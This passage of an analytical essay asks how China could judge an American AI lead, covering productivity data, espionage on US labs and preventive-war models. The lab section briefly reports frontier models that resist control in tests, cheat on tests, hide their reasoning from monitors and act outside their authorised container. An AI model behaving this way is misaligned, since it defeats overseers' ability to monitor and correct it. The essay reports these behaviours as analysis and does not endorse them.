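Electricity took even longer. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) traces the delay. The first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors provided only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Owners who switched often replaced the central steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines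 in the order of the work.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how a useful technology can lower measured productivity at first. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a day, and their company assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI. The other 90 make 90 units. Statisticians record a 10 percent fall in productivity because they count little or none of the new system as output, although it is a valuable asset. Later, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises 28 percent from its low point, although the true gain since the start is 15 percent. The three economists calculate that counting such hidden assets from computers and software would have made the level of American TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017.

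Brynjolfsson thinks the United States may now be moving from the low part of the curve to the rising part. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote in the Financial Times in early 2026 that AI was passing from experiments to practical use, though he wanted several more periods of strong growth to confirm it. His account is plausible, but it makes weak statistics hard to interpret, because a disappointing technology would also start slowly.

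### A small gain or an explosion

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is the best-known case for modest effects. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6 percent, by the average cost saving on those tasks, about 15 percent. The result is a rise in TFP of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 points a year, which is too small for statisticians to detect.

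Acemoglu took his cost savings from experiments with early chatbots, and newer models can complete a day's programming on their own. But even if AI took over more than four times as many tasks as he assumed and saved twice as much on each, the productivity gain would be only about 5.6 percent over ten years, or a little over half a point a year. A much larger gain would require effects his formula leaves out, such as AI speeding up science or doing nearly all work.

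Forecasts of explosive growth rest on the possibility that AI and robots could do almost any job. Today a richer economy can buy more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. If machines could do the workers' jobs, the economy could use its output to build more machines, which would produce more output in turn. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as growth above 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, the economy would double in size in about two years and eight months.

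The main objection to Davidson's forecast is that bottlenecks would limit growth. If half of all work still had to be done at human speed and nothing could replace it, output could only double, even if AI did the other half for free and everyone moved to the remaining jobs. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), where growth depends on what is essential but hard to improve. The 2026 results in mathematics and programming make it more plausible that AI can speed up research, but they do not show that it can run a port or a steelworks. Davidson's forecast therefore depends on robots as much as on language models.

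### How many years of data would it take?

One extra percentage point of growth a year falls between Acemoglu's forecast and Davidson's. How soon a statistician could detect it depends on how much growth normally varies. American output per hour grew by an average of 2.3 percent a year from 1988 to 2007, according to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a data series in the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. The standard deviation, or how far individual years usually strayed from the average, was 1.24 percentage points.

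Averaging over n years reduces this variation to 1.24/√n. Suppose an analyst accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of Δ points. The years of data needed are

n = ((1.64 + 0.84) × 1.24 / Δ)²

The 1.64 limits false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 percent. For a rise of one point, n is about 9.5 years.

| Rise in annual growth | Years of data needed |
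|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu) | About 1,900 |
| 0.5 points | 38 |
| 1 point | 9.5 |
| 2 points | 2.4 |
| 5 points or more | Less than 1 |

The formula assumes that the analyst knows the old average exactly. If the analyst had to estimate it from 20 earlier years, detecting one extra point would take 18 years. Recent data are also much noisier. Yearly growth ranged from 5.5 percent in 2020 to −1.6 percent in 2022, according to FRED, and if growth stayed that erratic, detection would take about 40 years. But the 1988–2007 figures include a real change of trend in the 1990s, which exaggerates the noise. Removing that change shortens the wait to about eight years.

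Economists can detect a change in productivity growth sooner by using more than one data series. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) adds wages and consumer spending, which should follow productivity in the long run. Using only the data available at the time, its model would have detected the acceleration of the 1990s within two years. The simple formula needs almost four years to detect a rise of that size, which was 1.6 percentage points.

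The model can also be wrong in real time. In November 2006 it indicated that fast productivity growth was continuing, but later data show that output per hour grew only 1.1 percent that year and 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. An analyst in Beijing who relied on the model would have thought the American productivity boom was continuing when it was already over.

### Does spread matter more than invention?

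Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more power from spreading a technology with many uses through its whole economy than from inventing it first or dominating the new industry that makes it. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, and the many schools that trained ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan later led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, but American companies made wider use of computers.

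If Ding is right, a seven-month lag between the two countries' best models matters little, because companies take far longer to reorganise. Chinese policy already fits his view, since it sets targets for adoption. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, made the same argument about AI on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026).

The evidence on adoption does not show a clear lead for either country. In August 2025, 55 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 and 37 percent of American workers used generative AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (2026). China's official internet survey counted 515 million users that June, or 36.5 percent of the population. The Chinese figure includes children and older people, so the real gap is probably smaller.

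Neither figure measures how much people do with AI. Soto and colleagues cite surveys finding that use remains shallow even in companies that have adopted it, and Knightley reports that only 2 to 3 percent of American households pay for AI. China is well ahead in factories, with 295,000 new industrial robots in 2024 against about 34,000 in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics, though many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI. Beijing's own targets may also make its adoption figures less useful as evidence, since officials who have to reach 70 percent adoption by 2027 have a reason to overcount.

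American companies could adopt AI without using American models. Edelman said that some privately admit they plan to use Chinese open models, which cost them about 5 percent as much. US productivity gains could therefore come partly from Chinese software, and China could have the same gains at the same time.

Ding's theory has limits when applied to AI because his cases are technologies that took decades to spread and could not help invent their successors. A state can also use AI for hacking or tracking submarines without adopting it throughout its economy. But his argument is persuasive for slower, economic shifts in power, and it gives Beijing an alternative to war, because China can speed up adoption at home whatever American laboratories do.

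### When the figures would reach Beijing

American economic statistics are hard to fake. President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025 after a weak jobs report, but tax receipts, company accounts and other countries' trade records would still expose a large fabrication. A budget dispute can delay the statistics, as it did the productivity figures for the end of 2025.

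Normal productivity figures should reassure Beijing very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing normal figures at this stage is 80 percent if a large and lasting shift is under way and 95 percent if it is not. An analyst who initially put the probability of such a shift at 20 percent should lower it only to about 17 percent after seeing normal figures.

A surge would be far more informative. If American output per hour began growing 30 percent a year, Beijing could notice from a single quarter's data, because the rise would be about seven times the normal quarterly variation of nearly 4 points that Kahn and Rich report. The US government would publish the first estimate within about five weeks of the quarter's end. If Chinese growth stayed at 5 percent, American resources would take about five years to triple relative to China's, so Beijing would have warning of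 a purely economic shift.

AI able to run much of an economy would probably be useful in war first. It could find flaws in command networks or design cheaper drones long before robots had rebuilt American industry, without any visible effect on GDP. If AI added one percentage point to annual US growth, a delay in detecting it would hardly matter, since even after nine years the American economy would be only about 9 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. But a government worried about a window closing within two or three years would have to decide before productivity figures could help. Even a spectacular quarter of US growth would not show whether China could follow within a year, which Beijing could judge better from its own factories and laboratories.

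## Intelligence on American AI laboratories

A powerful new AI system would exist inside an American laboratory well before it affected a public ranking, a battlefield or a productivity statistic. Outsiders see very little of the laboratories' unreleased work, so spies could add most to what Beijing knows by targeting the laboratories.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described advances in mathematics, science, hacking and AI research that had shocked the companies' researchers. They said staff found the models difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training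 new ones.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied in its reply that stronger models exist. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and people who want their employers to slow down have a reason to stress how powerful the models are. But part of the account is public knowledge. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Beijing therefore knows that hidden models exist and can do remarkable things, but not how many months ahead they are.

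### How long laboratories keep a model to themselves

OpenAI spent six months on safety work and refinement before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts. Some later delays before release look shorter. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, though OpenAI must have had the model longer. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before its limited release in April 2026.

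Chinese models usually trail American ones by seven months. With time horizons (the length of tasks models can complete) doubling every 3.6 months, that gap would let American models manage tasks about four times as long. If American laboratories were also holding back models six weeks ahead of their public ones, this would add little, raising the factor to about five. A hidden lead of six months would raise it to 12. Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would reduce these figures.

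American laboratories do not release every model they build. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for programming and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. The size of this hidden lead depends on the test. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 was only about a month ahead on an index of general ability. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A laboratory could therefore have a small hidden lead in most areas and a larger one in AI research, where a lead is most likely to compound.

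The gap between internal and public models may also widen. *AI Researchers' Views* reports what twenty researchers expected laboratories to do with models capable of AI research. Half thought companies would keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. One suggested that companies would sell cheaper models trained on the output of a hidden one, which would earn money and give rivals less to distil. Commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting all make it harder for companies to keep such models hidden.

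### What a careful reader can learn

American companies publish a good deal about themselves. A system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, describes the model's test results and known dangers. Anthropic's periodic risk reports also cover internal models, and the public learned of Model 2 from them. But the August report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it was published, and time horizons grow by about a fifth in a month. Anthropic also removes some passages from the public versions to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets.

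Legal requirements add only limited public information about companies' internal models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues explain in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to describe how they use a model in their own work. Neither specifies what companies must make public about internal models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is unclear, so a company may also be able to avoid some obligations.

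Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies disclose what share of their computing goes to internal models. Beijing would find this figure very useful, since a sharp rise could mean that AI was taking over a company's research. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the details only to regulators or trusted auditors if publishing them might push rivals to speed up.

Even American politicians struggle to get answers from AI laboratories. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, complained to Anthropic in September that it had not fully answered most of his questions. One was how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

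Share offerings give companies a reason to reveal more, since American law punishes firms that mislead investors. But a company preparing to sell shares also wants its technology to look valuable and its risks manageable. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies trying to impress Wall Street while reassuring governments. Job advertisements are less polished and can show where a laboratory plans to expand, but not what it has achieved.

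Former employees can say what they think of a lab's models, within the limits of their confidentiality agreements. When the researcher Marks resigned from Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported his view that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His remark could be a sign of alarming undisclosed models, or it could reflect who resigns in public, since contented employees rarely issue warnings.

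Accidents have revealed more than most of these sources. In March 2026 Anthropic left nearly 3,000 unpublished files publicly accessible. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that they included a draft announcement of Mythos, with a warning that it was far ahead of other models at hacking. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model. Days later the company accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. The first leak gave Beijing little extra notice of Mythos, because the model's limited release came less than two weeks later.

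### The Ding case and the state of security

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the best-documented case of a Chinese insider at an American AI company. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and began taking confidential files in 2022, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages, including material on the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the thefts were for the benefit of China.

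In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, upheld Ding's theft convictions but threw out the espionage ones. The evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's finding that nothing at the trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the state. Chhabria thought Ding had merely hoped to make money from the theft, which he called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding's lawyer had told the jury that his client never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*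 (2026).

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The case is weak evidence of what Chinese intelligence can do, because a disorganised thief is much easier to catch than a trained agent. The files also concerned how to build and run data centres. They might help a Chinese company catch up, but the Politburo could not learn from them how good Google's next model was.

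Public assessments suggest that a determined state could probably get into the laboratories. The American research organisation RAND grades security from level 1 to level 5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts frontier companies at about level 3, which should disrupt criminal gangs and disloyal staff but not the most capable states. In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. As ailabwatch notes, Anthropic does not claim that its security standard will stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

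Protecting ideas is even harder than protecting a finished model. A company can keep a model's files on guarded servers, but the company's methods also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that careless talk by employees is a major risk that technical controls alone cannot remove. Outside testers are another weak point because companies have no common system for granting or withdrawing their access, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*.

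None of this proves that Beijing has a good source inside a leading laboratory, but the absence of visible theft is not reassuring either. The Washington Times (2024) reports that a security official at one American laboratory was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's work. A competent intelligence service would be unlikely to reveal what it had stolen. It might also want only to know what the laboratory could do, in which case there would be no copied model to find.

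### What silence can reveal

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Two years later, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he looked in a university library for foreign reactions to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the silence meant the Americans were working on a bomb.

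Flyorov was right, but American physicists had agreed to withhold papers on fission in 1940, when their government was still spending very little on the subject. They did so largely to keep the papers from Germany. Someone who drew Flyorov's conclusion that year would have mistaken a precaution for a weapons programme. By 1942 Moscow also had better evidence, a secret British report on the bomb that its spies had obtained the year before.

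Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working on the bomb in Britain, used similar reasoning to reach a less alarming conclusion. He checked the lists of university lectures that a German physics journal printed each term. Most German physicists seemed to be teaching their usual courses in their usual places, which correctly suggested that Germany had no huge bomb project.

Analysts in Beijing could check whether well-known AI researchers have stopped publishing, posting online and going to conferences, or have moved somewhere unknown. They could also watch for armed guards at data centres or a government takeover of a laboratory. But silence would stand out less than it did among nuclear physicists in 1940, who normally published everything important, because AI companies already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

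Beijing would also struggle to distinguish tighter security from a hidden breakthrough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection to involve isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to stop the most capable states. A laboratory that adopted it would have to become quieter and better guarded even if it had discovered nothing. The timing of new security measures would not help Beijing much either, because laboratories may start on them well before any breakthrough. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) argues that they should start early, since secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months.

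The false-alarm rate depends heavily on how rare real breakthroughs are. The table covers 1,000 hypothetical situations, 50 of which involve a hidden and decisive American breakthrough. All its figures are invented.

| Sign | Seen in the 50 with a breakthrough | Seen in the 950 without | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish much less | 45 | 570 | 93% |
| Armed guards at the main sites | 40 | 190 | 83% |
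| Leading researchers drop out of sight together | 30 | 38 | 56% |
| Government takes over a laboratory | 20 | 10 | 33% |

With these figures, every sign except a takeover would produce mostly false alarms. Even a takeover could follow a dangerous accident or a political quarrel. Two or three signs together may not be much better evidence than one, since a single new security rule could produce them all. Flyorov's method would be more useful to Beijing if researchers in one narrow field, such as submarine detection, disappeared from view while their colleagues carried on as before.

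### How secret reports go wrong

A stolen document may have been planted to mislead Beijing. In the early 1980s the CIA learned from a French-run agent in the KGB which Western technologies the Soviet Union wanted, and arranged for Soviet buyers to get faulty versions. An American agency could do the same with AI research. Washington would benefit from a false method that wasted months of scarce Chinese computing time, or from a false report that a model had failed. Beijing could test a stolen method on a small scale, but would find it much harder to check a claim about what a secret model can do.

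Fear of planted information can make an intelligence service reject the truth. In 1943 Soviet intelligence decided that its five best British agents, recruited at Cambridge University, were probably working for British intelligence. One reason was that they reported little British spying against the Soviet Union, though there was little to report. Chinese officers convinced that every American AI laboratory works for the Pentagon could similarly distrust an honest source who found no sign of it.

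An honest source can also be wrong. People at AI companies hear a lot of enthusiasm from colleagues, and an agent in the sales department might pass it on as fact. The draft announcement that leaked in March called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". That was true, but a company could write it about almost every new flagship model. If an agent had stolen the same draft, officials in Beijing might have thought it much more significant just because it was secret.

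Headquarters can mistake its own suspicions for evidence when officers report what they were told to look for. During the Soviet alert of the early 1980s, KGB officers in London reported signs of war preparations that they did not believe in, because Moscow had ordered them to look. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, later said that these reports alarmed Moscow further. An order from Beijing to find signs of a secret American AGI project would probably produce some, whatever was happening in the laboratories. If Beijing instead made clear that it expected the United States to decline, its officers might leave out real signs of progress.

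The hardest problem is that a description of a model is a poor substitute for using it, and even its makers can be unsure what it can do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that by February 2026 Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed that it could not, as many as 17 percent of the whole staff might still disagree (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). A spy would usually have fewer people's opinions, from a less carefully chosen group.

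By August, Anthropic's tests could not measure Model 2 well either. There may be no useful test results to steal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether companies assess internal models as thoroughly as the ones they release. A spy who could run the model on problems chosen in Beijing would learn far more. But a few sessions would not show how the model performs over weeks of work, with thousands of copies running at once.

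### Access that calms and access that alarms

Good intelligence on American labs might make Beijing less afraid of a US lead in AI. Chinese analysts would see failed experiments, disappointed researchers and models that cheat on their tests, none of which appear in product announcements. According to Mills, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or show the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Generals might well hesitate to rely on such systems in a war.

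Access to American laboratories could also let China copy their advances quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen methods could save a rival years of work. At the rate of improvement they cite, stealing a year's worth of progress would be like tripling China's computing power for the same work. The United States would still have an advantage of about seven to one in chips, and China would need many chips to run a stolen model on a large scale. Still, a Chinese leader who expected to obtain each American advance within a few months would have much less reason to fear a lasting shift. That confidence might depend on a handful of agents, and it could disappear suddenly if Washington arrested them.

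The same access could reveal that the American lead was much larger than public models suggested. A Chinese government that thought it was seven months behind might discover that it was 13 months behind, and that AI was doing most of the research on the next American model. If its agents also obtained the methods, Beijing would learn how far behind it was and how to catch up at the same time. Its reaction would probably depend on whether it had enough chips to use those methods.

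## How uncertain evidence changes the incentive to strike first

Chinese leaders will probably have to decide how to respond to American AI before they know whether a large and lasting power shift is under way. The basic condition for preventive war assumes that the size of the shift is known. When the size is uncertain, a declining state can also wait for better evidence, and its rival may be able to grow stronger without being detected. Uncertainty can make war more or less likely, depending on what the declining state is unsure about and how soon it will find out.

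### A rival that can arm in secret

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid power shifts come from deliberate military investment. If a state can see its rival begin such an investment, its threat to attack leaves the rival no reason to begin. A hidden investment is more dangerous because the rival may hope to finish before anyone notices.

In the model, the rival first decides whether to invest. If it does, the declining state receives a signal with probability p. There are no false signals, so a signal proves that the rival invested, but the rival may have invested even if no signal arrives. The declining state then either attacks, which stops the investment, or offers terms just good enough for the rival to accept.

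The outcome depends on three quantities, each measured as a share of what the two states are bargaining over: the rival's gain from the completed investment (E), the total cost of a war (C), and the cost of the investment (k). Suppose E is 0.3, C is 0.2 and k is 0.1. Since E is larger than C, the declining state would rather fight than let an investment it knows about go ahead.

The proofs in Debs and Monteiro's online appendix (2016) show how good detection has to be to keep the peace. Suppose the declining state attacks only when it detects an investment. The rival escapes notice with probability 1 − p, so investing gains it (1 − p)E on average. If the declining state catches it, the rival loses only the money it spent, because the peace terms on offer were worth no more to it than a war. It therefore has no reason to invest when

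(1 − p)E ≤ k

With these figures, p has to be at least two thirds. The rival then does not invest, and there is no war.

If p is only 0.5, investing gains the rival 0.15 on average and costs 0.1, so it would invest if it could count on peace whenever the declining state saw nothing. But if it always invested, the declining state would always attack, and the investment would be wasted. Neither state can afford to be predictable. Let q be the probability that the rival invests. When the declining state sees nothing, the chance that the rival has invested anyway is

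q(1 − p) / (1 − qp)

War and peace are equally attractive to the declining state when this chance, multiplied by E, equals C. That happens when the chance is two thirds, which makes q 0.8. The rival is willing to invest sometimes and not others only if the two choices are equally attractive. If r is the probability that the declining state stays at peace after seeing nothing, then (1 − p)rE must equal k, which makes r two thirds.

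In 30 such confrontations, the rival would invest in 24 on average. The declining state would detect 12 of these investments and attack each time. In the other 18 confrontations it would detect nothing, although the rival had invested in 12 of them. The declining state would still attack in six of those 18, hitting four rivals that had invested and two that had not. Together with the 12 attacks on detected investments, that makes 18 wars in 30 confrontations, or 60 percent. One in nine of these wars would be a mistake, fought against a rival that had not invested.

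| Chance of detecting an investment | Rival invests | War | Share of wars that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| 25% | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 11% |
| 60% | 83% | 58% | 5% |
| 67% or more | 0% | 0% | – |

Better detection barely reduces the chance of war until the probability of detection reaches two thirds, when the chance of war falls to zero. Below that level, a declining state that trusts its intelligence more is more willing to keep the peace when it sees no sign of investment, and its rival takes advantage by investing more often. Real governments calculate less exactly, so the change would be more gradual.

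The appendix also covers a game that repeats forever, in which a completed investment keeps producing benefits, so the rival has much more to gain from one successful deception. If both states value each period at 90 percent of the one before, and the other figures stay the same, detection has to succeed about 97 percent of the time. The declining state can try to appease the rival with concessions, but these give the declining state a new reason to attack, since a war would also end the concessions.

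Debs and Monteiro find that effective preventive wars are more likely to target rivals that were not investing. If an attack would set a rival back for a long time, the declining state needs less suspicion to think it worthwhile. Their main example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, which began on ambiguous evidence of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

### Poor intelligence and the readiness to attack

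Intelligence services can also report a threat that does not exist. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies a state that may be building a nuclear bomb and an enemy whose intelligence service can miss a real bomb or report one that does not exist. The state can open its facilities to prove it has no bomb, but some governments would rather suffer an attack than do so, because they would lose face at home or look weak to other enemies. Saddam Hussein seems to have been in this position in 2003, since he feared Iran as well as the United States.

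In the paper's main example, the intelligence service is right 80 percent of the time, and nine suspects in ten are of the kind that never opens. A suspect of this kind builds the bomb 82 percent of the time, because it wants one badly and has a fair chance of escaping notice. Its enemy understands this, so it attacks every time the service reports a bomb and 37.5 percent of the time when it reports none. The overall chance of an attack is 73 percent, and some attacks hit a suspect that has no bomb even though the service correctly reported none.

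Better intelligence would make an attack much less likely. If the intelligence service were right 95 percent of the time and nothing else in the example changed, the suspect would build the bomb only about 6 percent of the time, and the chance of an attack would fall to about 9 percent. The enemy would never attack after a report of no bomb. It would sometimes hold back even after a report of a bomb, because bombs would be so rare that nearly half of those reports would be wrong.

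In this example, the switch between the two patterns comes when the intelligence is about 86 percent accurate. It happens only if the suspect wants the bomb enough to run a large risk for it. If the suspect would be fairly content without a bomb, its enemy is cautious however poor the intelligence is.

Beijing's intelligence on unreleased American models is probably well below that standard, and American companies clearly want advanced AI very much. But Jelnov and colleagues are writing about limited air strikes, such as Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor, which killed 11 people. They assume that the attacker would rather strike by mistake than leave a bomb in place. A mistaken war with the United States would do China so much harm that this assumption probably fails. The assumption is more plausible for covert sabotage of a data centre, so poor intelligence may encourage sabotage more than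 war.

### In AI, the investment is public

Both models concern a state that hides what it is building, but most American investment in AI is public. Beijing can already see that investment, but it needs to know how much power the investment will produce, and even the companies cannot be sure of that.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, peace holds when everyone can see an investment, because the threat of attack deters the rival from investing. American companies have invested anyway, with no sign that fear of a Chinese attack is slowing them. In the model's terms, they behave as if China would find a war too costly. That assumption is reasonable as long as the shift in power that Beijing expects (its size multiplied by its probability) is smaller than the cost of war. For example, with a shift of 0.3 and a war cost of 0.2, China would have a reason to attack only if it thought the shift was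 more than two-thirds likely.

The danger could therefore grow even if the United States changed nothing. If one dramatic result raised Beijing's estimate from 60 to 70 percent, Beijing's calculation would shift towards war even though American companies were building only what they had already announced.

The original model still fits the hidden part of American AI, such as unreleased models or a secret programme to track Chinese submarines.

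Uncertainty about what AI is worth also brings back Fearon's other cause of war, disagreement between two governments about who would win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side may judge its effect on the balance differently. Secret hacking could add to the confusion, because a government might enter a confrontation unaware that its enemy had already broken into its systems. Both sides could then expect to win. A preventive war can start without such a disagreement, but the disagreement would make any crisis over Taiwan harder to settle.

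### What a year's wait is worth

A government that is unsure how much power AI will produce can wait for better evidence. Waiting is valuable if that evidence arrives while the government can still act on it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that a lasting shift is under way. China would lose 100 units from the shift, or 40 from a war that would certainly stop it. Doing nothing carries an expected loss of 50, so Beijing would fight if it had to make a final choice today.

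Now suppose that Beijing can wait a year and will then know the truth. Let s be the chance that the window for action is still open by then. If there is no shift, waiting costs nothing. If there is one, Beijing fights at a cost of 40 if the window is open and loses 100 if it has closed. The average cost of waiting is

0.5 × [40s + 100(1 − s)] = 50 − 30s

This is less than 40 when s is greater than one third. If the window had a 90 percent chance of staying open, the average loss from waiting would be 23, compared with 40 from fighting at once. The loss is smaller because in half of cases the year's evidence shows that there was no reason to fight.

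If the year would bring no new evidence, the loss from waiting would be 50 − 10s, which is never less than 40, so delay would only risk letting the window close. Beijing therefore has a reason to wait if its doubts will soon be resolved, but a reason to act early if they will outlast the window.

Most evidence falls between these extremes. The next table shows how the threshold changes if a sign that appears during the year is sometimes wrong, both when the shift is real and when it is not.

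| How often the sign is right | Waiting is better if the chance of the window staying open is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 60% | Never |

A sign that is right 60 percent of the time carries some information but is worthless here. A reassuring sign would lower Beijing's belief in the shift only from 50 to 40 percent. At 40 percent, Beijing expects to lose as much by doing nothing as by fighting, so the sign could never make peace the better choice.

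Beijing's starting belief also matters. If it put the chance of a lasting shift below 40 percent, it would have no reason to fight. If it put the chance at 80 percent, and a year of waiting would reveal whether the shift would last, waiting would be better only if the window had more than an 83 percent chance of staying open. That threshold is high because a government that is already nearly convinced has little to learn from waiting and a lot to lose.

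The illustration overstates the case for war because it assumes that fighting always stops the shift. If a war failed to do so, China would suffer the losses from both the war and the shift. At a 50 percent belief, fighting would beat doing nothing only if the war had more than an 80 percent chance of stopping the shift. Even if Beijing were certain of the shift, the war would need more than a 40 percent chance. A war over Taiwan would leave the chips already in American data centres running, so Chinese planners probably could not be confident of an 80 percent chance.

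Some indicators would resolve Beijing's doubts much sooner than others. Chinese laboratories should learn within about a year whether they can still match American models after the usual delay. Productivity statistics could take most of a decade to show an extra percentage point of growth, but a shift that slow would also leave Beijing a long window for striking first. Military capabilities that can appear quickly and stay hidden are the worst case, because that window could close before Beijing had any evidence.

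### Evidence from earlier power shifts

These ideas are hard to test on past wars because they depend on how far leaders expected the balance of power to shift, and few leaders recorded their estimates. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, a statistical study, builds a model to forecast each state's future power and uses the forecasts in place of leaders' expectations. It finds support for the basic theory that expected shifts lead to war.

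Dong (2024), in *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, estimates how uncertain states were at the time about future military power, and uses this to measure the uncertainty around each expected shift in power. Large expected shifts made states more likely to start wars, but this effect weakened as the uncertainty grew.

A government that cared only about average outcomes would treat a 50 percent chance of losing 100 the same as a certain loss of 50. Dong's result is therefore a sign that governments in doubt have often preferred to wait, or have been reluctant to accept the certain losses of a war to avoid an uncertain one. That is mildly reassuring about AI. But Dong's measure concerns military power in general, and how leaders reacted to uncertainty about the size of a neighbour's army may be a poor guide to how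 they would react to a technology whose value nobody knows. States that faced uncertain shifts in power may also have differed in other ways from those that faced clear ones.

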